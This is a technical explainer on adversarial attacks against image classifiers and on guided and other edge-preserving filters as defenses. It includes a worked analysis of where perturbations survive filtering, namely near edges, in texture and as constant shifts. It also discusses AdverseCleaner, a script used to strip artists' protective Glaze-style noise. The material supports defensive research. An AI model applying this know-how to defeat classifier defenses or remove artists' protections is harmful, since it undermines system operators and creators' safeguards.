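# Guided and other edge-preserving filters as a defense against adversarial images, and the attacks on them

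## Adversarial images and the idea of filtering them first

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a label such as "truck" or "airplane". The change is often too small for a person to notice. Edge-preserving filters, such as the guided, bilateral and median filters, are a much older image-processing technique. They smooth small variations in brightness and color but keep large jumps, such as the outline of an object, sharp. Medical and satellite imaging use them to remove noise without blurring important features. Filtering an adversarial image before classifying it may remove enough of the attacker's change for the classifier to give the correct label.

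Whether filtering works depends a good deal on how the attacker made the perturbation, the difference between the adversarial image and the original.

### How a gradient becomes an attack

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the wrong answer. The training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image. This gives one number per pixel value, which is positive where brightening would raise the loss and negative where darkening would.

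Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a very cheap attack on this. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) ignores how large each number is and keeps only its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, J is the loss, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed. The attack changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which takes only one gradient computation.

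Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose some part of the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. This change grows with n even if the limit per pixel stays the same, and n is 3,072 for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 150,000 for one of 224 by 224. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. A perturbation can therefore look like noise but affect the network very differently, which is a problem for filters designed for ordinary noise.

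FGSM relies on the loss rising in a straight line to the edge of the budget, which it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from a random point inside the budget and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, against a network they had hardened against attacks. With the same network and budget each time, accuracy was 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under twenty.

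FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went looking for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. In its most common form their attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and f measures how far the wrong label's score still trails the best of the other labels. The attacker finds the constant c by binary search: too small and the label never flips, too large and the perturbation comes out bigger than necessary. A further setting, the confidence, demands that the wrong label win by a margin. At zero confidence the image ends up barely on the wrong side of the line, and almost any disturbance may tip it back. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out that merely rounding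 pixel values to 8 bits can sometimes defeat an older attack of this smallest-change type. A filter that does well against a zero-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack has therefore passed a fairly gentle test.

### Measuring the change and the damage

Two measures of size dominate the literature. The L∞ ("L-infinity") size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. (A less common measure, L0, counts the pixels that differ at all.)

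Digital images normally store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3 percent of the range. An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker can use it to change all 3,072 values in an image by a little over 2 levels each, or to change a single value by half the full range.

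Real attackers need not respect either limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real-world threats poorly, but defend them as a test because a method that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might lower it.

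The best-established way to raise robust accuracy changes the classifier itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model over and over while it learns, and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels attached. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2 or 90.4 percent, depending on the kind of noise. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the procedure as a single problem:

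minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker picks the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximizes the loss L. The developer picks the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The network that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2 percent with ordinary training but 87.3 percent with adversarial training. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) put the extra computation at about nine times that of normal training, and note that the protection is tied to the kinds of attack used in training. These drawbacks are much of the reason people keep returning to something as simple as a filter.

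For years, defenses were hard to compare because researchers tested their own with attacks that were badly tuned or failed for technical reasons. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB uses gradients to look for a nearby misclassified image, and the Square Attack uses no gradients but queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and nearly all scored lower than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. In one model, the gradients had vanished almost everywhere, which stalled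 PGD. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

*RobustBench* (2020) turned this kind of testing into a public leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 has 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 percent on clean images. ImageNet, with its larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is harder. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12 percent clean accuracy and 46.69 percent robust accuracy, even with the budget halved to 4/255.

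The leaderboard restricts which defenses it accepts because some make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. Only an attack tailored to such a defense will expose its weakness. Filters may be defenses of this kind, so a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence on its own that a filtered classifier is robust.

### The case for a filter

Kurakin and colleagues write that the perturbations from many attacks look to a human observer like high-frequency noise, a fine speckle that changes from one pixel to the next. Natural images, by contrast, consist largely of smooth patches, such as sky, skin or painted metal, with fairly abrupt boundaries between them. If the speckle comes from the attack rather than the photograph, removing it should weaken the attack more than it reduces the classifier's accuracy.

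A filter is also easy to add to an existing classifier. It changes only the input, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the model, and it can be combined with adversarial training. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains the benefit in another way: smoothing merges many slightly different images into one, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

The obvious smoothing operation is plain blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighborhood. This reduces adversarial noise but also softens edges. For example, a row of pixels crossing from a dark patch to a bright one might have the values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels might turn them into 58, 42, 58, 192, 208, 192. Averaging over three neighbors brings the second value to about 53 and the fifth to about 197, so the noise at those pixels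 shrinks from 8 levels to less than 3. But the two values at the boundary become about 97 and 153, which turns the sharp jump into a ramp, and the classifier needs sharp jumps to tell one shape from another.

An edge-preserving filter exploits the difference in scale between the attacker's changes, which are at most 8 levels, and the jump at the boundary, which is about 150. A filter that averages pixel values of 42 and 58 but keeps 58 apart from 192 can remove much of the speckle and leave the outline where it was.

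This argument has two weak points. First, fur, grass and fabric also consist of small variations, so the filter smooths them along with the attack. Second, the speckle may be only the visible part of the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues remark in a footnote that adversarial perturbations, when blurred, often turn out to have significant low-frequency components, which are broad, gentle shifts that people notice less. Smoothing over a small neighborhood does little to remove these.

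Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 100 images for each, and its average accuracy under attack was 2.27 percent. A median filter with a window of only 2 by 2 pixels raised that to 77.27 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 94.84 to 89.29 percent. Filtered accuracy varied widely by attack. It was 83 to 87 percent against the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 38 percent against FGSM, the crudest of the eleven, whose perturbations were two to three times as large in L2 norm. The filter seems to have worked better on images that were only just misclassified.

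### What the attacker knows

In those experiments the attacker had the classifier and all its weights but did not know that images were filtered before reaching it. This is called an unaware attacker. How effective a filter seems depends heavily on whether it is tested against an unaware attacker or a better-informed one.

An adaptive attacker knows the filter as well as the classifier, and designs the attack against both together. An intermediate attacker suspects a filter but doesn't know its type or strength. This uncertainty probably helps the defender little, since a typical filter has only a couple of settings and the attacker can try several possibilities.

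Other attackers cannot see inside the model and can only submit images and read the labels or scores that come back. They may use these answers to train a substitute model and compute gradients on it to create adversarial images, since adversarial examples for one model often fool another. They may also search for adversarial images directly, by trial and error. In both cases the answers come from the whole system, including the filter, so these attackers can adjust to the filter without knowing that it exists.

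Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed that a 3-by-3 blur works well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but not against one who does. When the attacker didn't know, the blur stopped 80 percent of zero-confidence adversarial examples from fooling the classifier, and high-confidence examples needed perturbations three times as large to survive it. But averaging over a small window is mathematically the same as adding a layer to the front of the network, so an attacker who knew about the blur could use the usual method on the enlarged network. This attack needed perturbations that were, on average, no larger than those needed without the blur.

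Carlini, Athalye and colleagues conclude that resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defense is a bare minimum, and doesn't show how the defense will hold up against any other attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Kurakin and colleagues agree that preprocessing fails once the attacker knows the model and the defense, but report that it can be effective in practice when the attacker does not. A denoising defense won the 2017 competition they organized, in which teams wrote their attacks without access to the defenses they would face.

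Edge-preserving filters have done poorly in more recent tests. Stalder and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with a bilateral filter in front of it and attacked that model with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 1.0 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the same kind of network without the filter.

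## How the guided filter treats a small perturbation

The guided filter is newer than the bilateral and median filters, and its formula is simple enough that we can calculate how much of a given perturbation survives it. He, Sun and Tang introduced it in *Guided Image Filtering* (2010) and published a longer journal version in 2013. They designed it for photography, where it can bring out detail, remove haze and reduce noise. He and Sun note in *Fast Guided Filter* (2015) that MATLAB and OpenCV, two standard image-processing packages, had both added it by then.

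### Fitting a line in every window

The filter takes an input image p, which it smooths, and a guide image I, which shows where the edges are. The guide can be another picture of the same scene, such as a photograph taken with flash. It can also be an image produced by a trained neural network, as Stimpel, Syben and colleagues (2019) proposed for medical scans in *Multi-modal Deep Guided Filtering for Comprehensible Medical Image Processing*. In self-guided filtering, the guide is the input itself.

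The filter works in small square windows. Window k is centered on pixel k and has radius r, so it is 2r+1 pixels wide. Within each window, the filter assumes that the output q is a linear function of the guide:

qᵢ = aₖIᵢ + bₖ, for every pixel i in window k

The slope aₖ and the intercept bₖ are constant within the window. A textbook chapter also titled *Guided image filtering* plots each pixel as a dot, with its guide value on the horizontal axis and its input value on the vertical axis. The filter fits the best straight line to the dots and takes the output from that line. If the guide jumps by some amount, the output jumps by aₖ times that amount.

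The best line is the one that minimizes this cost:

E(aₖ, bₖ) = Σᵢ [ (aₖIᵢ + bₖ − pᵢ)² + λaₖ² ]

The first term measures how far the output is from the input. If this were the only term, a self-guided filter would do nothing, since a = 1 and b = 0 reproduce the input exactly. The second term penalizes steep slopes. Its weight λ is called the regularization, and it sets the filter's strength. (Papers on the filter write it as ε, the symbol used here for the attacker's budget.)

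Minimizing the cost takes two steps of calculus. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

bₖ = p̄ₖ − aₖμₖ

where p̄ₖ is the mean of the input in the window and μₖ is the mean of the guide. Substituting this into the cost and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

aₖ = covₖ(I, p) / (σₖ² + λ)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the guide's pixel values in the window, or their average squared distance from their mean. The covariance covₖ(I, p) measures how much the guide and the input rise and fall together.

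Windows overlap, so each pixel belongs to (2r+1)² of them, and each of those windows gives its own line. The filter averages their slopes and intercepts and computes the final output from the averages:

qᵢ = āᵢIᵢ + b̄ᵢ

The filter takes little computation even though it uses many windows. Every quantity in these formulas comes from averages over square windows. The variance, for instance, is the mean of the squared pixel values minus the square of their mean. A box filter, the standard routine for such averages, keeps a running sum, adding the values that enter and subtracting the ones that leave as the window moves by one pixel. The work per pixel is therefore the same for a window 3 pixels wide as for one 33 pixels wide. The general filter needs six of these averaging passes, and the self-guided filter needs four.

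### The variance rule

In self-guided filtering I and p are the same image, and the covariance of an image with itself is its variance. The solutions become

a = σ² / (σ² + λ) and b = (1 − a)μ

Deng, Galetto and colleagues (2021) point out in *A guided edge-aware smoothing-sharpening filter based on patch interpolation model* that the output in each window is then a weighted average of the original pixel and the window mean, aI + (1 − a)μ. The filter therefore preserves the window mean and shrinks each pixel's deviation from it by the factor a.

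Where the variance is well below λ, a is close to 0 and the filter replaces each pixel with something close to the local mean. Where the variance is well above λ, a is close to 1 and the pixels hardly change. The MathWorks documentation for *imguidedfilter*, MATLAB's version of the filter, describes λ as a "soft threshold on variance". The threshold is soft because the amount of smoothing changes gradually as the variance crosses it. At σ² = λ, the filter halves each pixel's difference from the local mean. MATLAB's default is λ = 0.01 for brightness values from 0 to 1, which puts the halfway point at a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 levels in an ordinary digital image.

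The variance rule does not distinguish edges from other variation. A faint outline where brightness steps by 0.1 has a variance of 0.0025, so with λ = 0.01 the filter keeps only 20 percent of the step in a window centered on it. It keeps 50 percent of the variation in coarse grass with a standard deviation of 0.1. He et al. list this as a limitation of their filter, noting that what counts as an edge depends on context and that some textures are stronger than some edges.

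Within a window, the guided filter multiplies the edge, the texture and the perturbation by the same factor a, so the perturbation stays as large relative to the picture's own detail as it was before filtering. The filter can only flatten windows that contain little detail.

The same formula appears in AV1, a widely used video format. *A Technical Overview of AV1* (2020) calls the quantity in λ's place a "noise variance", but to remove most of an adversarial perturbation, λ has to be many times larger than the perturbation's variance. The filter computes the variance of the image with the perturbation already in it, so if λ only equals the perturbation's variance, half of the perturbation gets through on an otherwise flat patch.

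### What is left of an eight-level perturbation

Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard pattern using the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel goes up or down by 8 levels, and its direct neighbors go the other way. The filter is self-guided with λ = 0.01.

On a flat patch, such as clear sky, all the variance comes from the checkerboard. It is 0.031², or just under 0.001, so a is about 0.001/0.011, or 9 percent. The filter therefore shrinks the checkerboard's amplitude from 8 levels to about 0.7.

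When the same checkerboard lies across an edge where brightness steps from 0.25 to 0.75, and the window has about half its pixels on each side, the step has a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. The checkerboard adds almost nothing to this, so a is about 86 percent, and nearly 7 of the attacker's 8 levels remain in this window.

Finally, suppose the attacker brightens every pixel in the neighborhood by 8 levels. The mean also rises by 8 levels, so each pixel's distance from it stays the same. The variance and slope therefore don't change, and the output is exactly 8 levels brighter. In *Unsharp Mask Guided Filtering*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrite the filter's output as approximately a smoothed copy of the image plus ā times the difference between the image and that copy. A constant shift raises the image and the smoothed copy equally, so their difference doesn't change and the output rises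 by the full shift, whatever the value of ā.

The next table shows how much of each perturbation survives within a single window at three values of λ. The texture column assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 and a pattern unrelated to the checkerboard.

| λ | Checkerboard on a flat patch | Checkerboard on texture | Checkerboard across the step | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
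| 0.01 | 9% | 52% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 100% |

At a given setting, the guided filter lets more of the input through unchanged at edges, in texture and at low frequencies. Increasing λ reduces this only at edges and in texture. No value of λ removes a constant shift, so the low-frequency components that Kurakin and colleagues noticed are a problem for this filter too. An attacker who knows this can concentrate the perturbation where the filter lets it through.

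The 86 percent applies to one window centered on the edge. The final output at each pixel averages many windows, some of which lie mostly or entirely on one side of the edge. With r = 4, this averaging lowers the share of the checkerboard that survives right next to the edge to about 73 percent. It also spreads the effect outward, because any window that touches the edge has a high variance and therefore a steep slope. Survival is still 41 percent at the fifth pixel from the edge and doesn't fall to the flat-patch figure of 9 percent until the ninth. More of the checkerboard therefore survives in a band 8 pixels wide on each side of an outline. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so one vertical outline down the middle puts half of the image inside these bands. Averaged over such an image, about 27 percent of the checkerboard survives, three times as much as in a flat patch.

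Accounts of the filter disagree about whether averaging also blurs the edge itself. The textbook chapter argues that it does not, because windows around a strong edge mostly agree on a steep slope. *Gaussian highpass guided image filtering* (Zhao and He, 2025) names the same averaging as one of two main reasons why the filter blurs edges. Each is partly right. With r = 4 and λ = 0.01, the jump between the two pixels at the boundary shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.41, whereas an ordinary blur with the same window would cut it to less than 0.06. However, the filter also brightens the dark side of the edge by about 11 levels at the boundary, fading out over 8 pixels, and darkens the bright side by the same amount. This smear, which photographers call a halo, is larger at the boundary than any change the attacker was allowed to make.

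The fraction of a perturbation that survives the filter depends partly on the perturbation's own variance, so it rises with the budget. Doubling the checkerboard to 16 levels quadruples its variance. On a flat patch, the surviving fraction then rises from 9 to 28 percent, and the remaining amplitude rises about sixfold, from 0.7 levels to 4.5. Hardly anything remains of a 4-level checkerboard. A filter that looks effective against one budget may therefore be much weaker against a slightly larger one.

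For a color input guided by a color image, MATLAB's version filters red, green and blue separately, each with its own guide channel. An edge in green but not in blue therefore helps preserve only the green part of the perturbation. Other versions combine the guide's color channels in one fit, so the survival rate depends on how the perturbation's color compares with the colors that vary in the window.

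### Choosing the radius and the regularization

λ determines how much variation a window needs before the filter preserves that variation, and the radius r determines how large a neighborhood the filter measures and averages over. According to the documentation for Wolfram's *GuidedFilter*, the filter typically averages out features smaller than r and leaves larger ones. When λ is zero, the self-guided filter returns its input unchanged at any radius.

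A larger radius removes slower variations. For example, if a perturbation consists of stripes whose brightness rises and falls by 8 levels over 36 pixels, then on a flat patch with λ = 0.01, about 98 percent of it survives at r = 1, 81 percent at r = 4, and a little under half at r = 8. Here the filter is close to two plain averages in a row, and a plain average cancels a wave only if the window covers a good part of the wave's length.

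But a larger radius also widens the band around each edge where the filter lets more of the perturbation through. In the CIFAR-10 image with one vertical outline, an average of 27 percent of the checkerboard survives at r = 4, compared with roughly 15 percent at r = 1. A defender who enlarges the window to remove slowly varying perturbations therefore lets more of the fine ones through near edges. This limits how large the radius can usefully be on small images, where few pixels are far from an edge.

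The window size and λ also interact, because the variance in a window depends on its size. Suppose an attacker uses the usual L2 budget of 0.5 to change a single pixel value in a flat patch by half the full range. In a 3 by 3 window, this produces a variance of about 0.025. That is well above λ, so the filter treats the spot like an edge, and 74 percent of the change survives. In a 9 by 9 window, the variance is only 0.003 because it is averaged over 81 pixels, and 24 percent of the change survives.

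λ also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Variance is measured in squared units of brightness, so when brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, λ has to be 255² times larger to have the same effect. MATLAB makes this adjustment itself and uses a default of 650.25 for such images. Similarly, *Edge-directed geometric partitioning for versatile video coding* (2026) uses the self-guided formula before detecting edges in video and multiplies λ by the square of the pixel range. If someone mistakenly applied λ = 0.01 to values from 0 to 255, the checkerboard would have a variance of 64 and the filter would let through more than 99.9 percent of it. A reported value of λ means little unless the scale comes with it.

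Photo-editing settings vary widely, so they don't help much in choosing a default for defense. For smoothing, He and colleagues use r = 4 and λ = 0.1², 0.2² and 0.4² (0.01 to 0.16). For refining the outline of a cut-out object, where the guide's fine detail should pass through, He and Sun use r = 60 and λ = 0.001² (one millionth).

### Compared with the bilateral filter

The bilateral filter also averages nearby pixels, but gives less weight to those that differ in color from the center pixel. Its spatial width roughly corresponds to the guided filter's r, and its range width to the square root of λ. This is why He and colleagues write λ as 0.1² when they compare the guided filter with a bilateral filter of range width 0.1. Wolfram's documentation uses the same conversion and describes the results as similar.

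He and colleagues designed the guided filter to fix two weaknesses of the bilateral filter, one of which is its slowness. A straightforward bilateral filter computes a weight for every pixel in the window around every pixel in the image, so doubling the radius takes about four times as much work. Faster versions approximate the result, for example by sorting brightness into a limited number of bins. In He and colleagues' comparison, one such version took 40 milliseconds per million pixels with 32 bins and 80 milliseconds with 64. The guided filter took 80 milliseconds and computed its result exactly. At that rate, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 4 milliseconds.

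He and Sun made the filter faster still by computing the slopes and intercepts on a shrunken copy of the image, enlarging them to full size and applying them to the original guide. Shrinking by a factor of four in each direction makes the filter more than ten times as fast, and they report almost no visible loss of quality. But the shortcut may weaken the defense even when the image looks the same to a person. If the program shrinks the image by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, it keeps only one color of the checkerboard. On a flat patch, the shrunken copy is then uniformly too bright or too dark, and the filter turns a speckle it could have removed into a constant shift of 8 levels. Averaging pixels when shrinking the image largely avoids this.

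The bilateral filter's other weakness is gradient reversal, where "gradient" means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the loss gradient that attackers use. Photo editors often smooth an image, subtract the result from the original to get a detail layer, and amplify that detail. Near a strong edge, the bilateral filter's average leans toward the pixels on one side, and the detail layer can fluctuate sharply. When He and colleagues multiplied the detail by five and added it back, brightness fell in some places where it had originally risen, which produced false outlines. The guided filter largely avoids this because its output follows the guide's rises and falls, scaled by a slope that changes slowly from pixel to pixel.

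For defending a classifier, the guided filter's speed is probably more useful than its avoidance of gradient reversal, because gradient reversal shows up most clearly when someone amplifies the detail layer, and a filter used as a defense only smooths. Neither advantage makes the guided filter better at distinguishing an attack from real detail.

### Variants that adjust λ across the image

The original filter uses one λ for the whole image. A value high enough to smooth out noise in the sky also softens outlines and leaves halos, while a low value preserves the outlines but doesn't remove the noise. Several later filters therefore vary λ across the image.

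Li, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Weighted Guided Image Filtering*, divide λ by an edge-aware weight:

Γₖ = average over all pixels i of (vₖ + τ) / (vᵢ + τ)

Here vₖ is the guide's variance in a 3-by-3 window around pixel k, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight is usually above 1 at edges, which lowers λ there, and below 1 in flat areas, which raises it. The running time stays proportional to the number of pixels. In the 32-pixel-wide image with one outline and a checkerboard over it, the weighting slightly reduces how much of the checkerboard survives on the flat parts, from 9 to about 8 percent. In windows centered on the edge, it raises survival from 86 to more than 99 percent.

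*Gradient Domain Guided Image Filtering* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses a weight that combines the variation in a 3-by-3 window with the variation in the full window, which separates edges from fine detail more accurately. It also replaces the penalty λa² with λ(a − γ)², using the weighted λ, where γ is close to 1 at edges and close to 0 in flat areas. A heavy penalty in the original filter pushes every slope toward 0, but here it pushes the slope at an edge toward 1, so a stronger setting no longer suppresses a perturbation there.

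Zhao and He describe another variant in which the weight on λ is zero wherever neighboring pixels differ by more than a threshold estimated from the image. Without that penalty, the self-guided slope is 1, so a window centered on such an edge passes everything in it. *Enhanced Edge-Perceptual Guided Image Filtering* (2023) reports that halos return in the adaptive filters of both Li and colleagues and Kou and colleagues as λ grows, because their edge weights become too small to counteract λ, so it proposes larger weights.

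Other researchers have kept λ fixed and either replaced the plain average over overlapping windows with a weighted one or moved the window to one side of the pixel so that it is less likely to straddle an edge. Zhao and He instead change the underlying model, adding a weighted share of the guide's fine detail to a smoothed copy of the input. Their versions outperformed the filters they were based on in smoothing, noise removal, haze removal and three other photographic tasks.

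Sharp outlines help in these tasks and also help a classifier, so variants with edge-aware weights may reduce accuracy on clean images less than the original filter does at the same λ. But the weights preserve outlines by making the filter smooth less around them, which also lets through any perturbation the attacker has placed there.

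## When the guide image carries the attack

The guided filter can also use a guide that differs from its input. For example, a defender can smooth an attacked image heavily, then restore the outlines by filtering the result with the unsmoothed image as the guide. But the unsmoothed image still contains the perturbation, and the filter can copy it into the output even if the input is clean.

### From the guide into the output

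With a separate guide, the slope in each window keeps its general form, a = cov(I, p) / (σ² + λ). Putting the intercept back into the line gives the output at pixel i:

qᵢ = p̄ + a(Iᵢ − μ)

The input p affects this only through its mean p̄ and its share in the slope. All the variation from pixel to pixel comes from the guide. Now suppose the guide is a clean picture J plus a perturbation δ whose mean is about zero and which is unrelated to J and to the input. Then

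a = cov(J, p) / (var(J) + var(δ) + λ)

qᵢ = p̄ + a(Jᵢ − μ) + aδᵢ

The last term is the attack, multiplied by the same slope that carries the edge.

For example, suppose a clean input has a value of 50 on one side of an edge and 150 on the other, with half the window on each side. Its variance is 50², or 2,500. The guide has the same edge plus a checkerboard of ±8 levels, which adds a variance of 64. With λ = 16, the slope is 2,500/2,580, or about 0.97. The bright side of the input was a uniform 150, but its output pixels alternate between about 156 and 141, so the filter has copied nearly all of the attacker's checkerboard from the guide into the output.

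On a flat patch, by contrast, none of the checkerboard returns. A uniform input has zero covariance with any guide, so the slope is zero and the output is the input's mean. If the input and the guide share a texture, part of the checkerboard returns: 4.4 levels when the texture's standard deviation is 10 levels, and 7.1 levels when it is 25.

Raising λ helps little. At λ = 650, MATLAB's default on this scale, 6.2 levels of the perturbation still return at the edge, and the filter shrinks the edge by the same proportion as the perturbation.

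The filter's output is a weighted average of input values, and the textbook chapter on guided filtering shows that the weights depend on the guide. Two pixels on the same side of an edge get a large weight for each other, and two pixels on opposite sides get a small one. The perturbation changes these weights from one pixel to the next, so it can alter the output even though the input is clean. The weights can also be negative, which is how an input with no value above 150 produces an output of 156.

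The input limits how much damage the guide can do. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so within a window the term a(I − μ) never varies more than the input does. The guide therefore cannot add a strong pattern where the input is nearly smooth. Across the edge in the example, however, the limit is a standard deviation of 50 levels, far more than an attacker with a budget of 8 needs.

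These figures are for a single window. With r = 4, averaging over all the windows that cover a pixel lowers the returning share to 85 percent right next to the edge, 42 percent at the fifth pixel, and zero at the ninth.

### AdverseCleaner

AdverseCleaner, a widely copied script that the developer lllyasviel released in 2023, has this flaw. It removes adversarial noise from pictures without a neural network, and people have used it to strip the noise that Glaze, a protection tool for artists, adds to their work. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models* (2024) reproduces the code, which first runs a bilateral filter 64 times over neighborhoods 5 pixels wide, with both widths set to 8. It then runs a guided filter four times with r = 4 and λ = 16 on values from 0 to 255. All four passes use the original, unfiltered picture as the guide.

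The guided stage is presumably there to restore outlines softened by 64 rounds of smoothing. On 28 March 2023 the developer added a warning to the project's page that the guided filter was "not safe enough" because the guide already contained adversarial noise and might bring it back. The developer suggested processing the bilateral filter's output in some other way, but had little time to try. The original page is gone, but toyxyz's copy of *AdverseCleaner* includes the warning and describes the script as removing "some" adversarial noise. Ecu's backup of *AdverseCleaner*, an earlier copy without the warning, has "any" instead of "some" in the same sentence.

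By then others had already built on the script. p1atdev's *stable-diffusion-webui-adverse-cleaner-tab* (2023), a plug-in for a popular image-generation program, dates from 20 March, eight days before the warning. The version that Poiuytrezay1 (2023) posted in November as *Remove adversarial noise from images* still used the unfiltered original as its guide.

Running the guided filter four times brings back more of the perturbation than running it once. After the first pass, the areas beside an edge contain some of the perturbation, so they covary with the guide, and the next pass computes a nonzero slope where the first computed zero. For the clean 100-level edge above, four passes raise the share that returns from 85 to 89 percent next to the edge and from 42 to 60 percent at the fifth pixel. At the ninth pixel, the share rises from zero to about 23 percent.

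Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, measured how well the AdverseCleaner script works on pictures with protective perturbations of up to 16 levels. Owners add these perturbations so that image generators cannot edit or imitate the pictures well. Xue and Chen had a generator lightly edit each picture, then compared the results with clean pictures by Fréchet inception distance, on which lower means more alike. Unprotected pictures scored 166 and pictures protected with Mist scored 372. AdverseCleaner reduced the Mist score to 282, closing a little under half of the gap between protected and unprotected pictures. Across the eight protection methods they tested, it closed between 36 and 52 percent of the gap.

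The shortfall is what one would expect if the guide were putting back part of the noise, but it doesn't prove that this happened. Xue and Chen tested the whole script and did not run the bilateral stage alone, so the shortfall may come partly from noise that the bilateral passes never removed.

### Smoothing the guide first

Smoothing the guide as well limits how much of the attack can return through it. If smoothing cuts the checkerboard in the guide from 8 levels to 2, at most about 2 levels can return. But edge-preserving filters leave the most noise around edges, where the guided filter's slope is also steepest, so the output copies the guide most closely where the guide is noisiest. A plain blur would clean the guide more evenly, but it would also soften the outlines that the guide is there to supply. If the guide and the input are the same smoothed image, the filter is self-guided again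 and cannot recover an outline that the smoothing has lost.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives another reason not to count on a clean guide. It examined how various purifiers (any processing that tries to remove a perturbation before classification) respond to attacked images. The purifiers rarely restored the clean image. Mostly they weakened the perturbation or turned it in a consistent direction.

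A defender can also update the guide between rounds of filtering. *Deep Texture and Structure Aware Filtering Network for Image Smoothing* (2017) distinguishes static guides, which stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which the method refines at each round to suppress more detail. AdverseCleaner's guide was static. Suppose a defender instead ran a self-guided filter four times, with λ = 16, and used each output as the next round's input and guide. On a flat patch, the checkerboard would shrink from 8 levels to 6.4, 4.6, 2.6 and finally 0.8. In a window centered on the 100-level edge, about 7.8 levels would remain after all four rounds. Updating the guide therefore fixes the flat areas, which were already easier to clean than the edges.

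### A guide from another sensor

The formula favors the defender if the guide comes from a sensor the attacker cannot reach. With the checkerboard in the input and a clean guide, the slope at the edge is 2,500/2,516, so more than 99 percent of the edge survives. The checkerboard affects the output only through the window mean, where its ups and downs cancel to about a tenth of a level. No self-guided setting does nearly as well, because a self-guided filter has to treat the edge and the noise on it alike. The input and guide need not look similar. If tissue is bright in one medical scan and dark in the other, the slope becomes negative.

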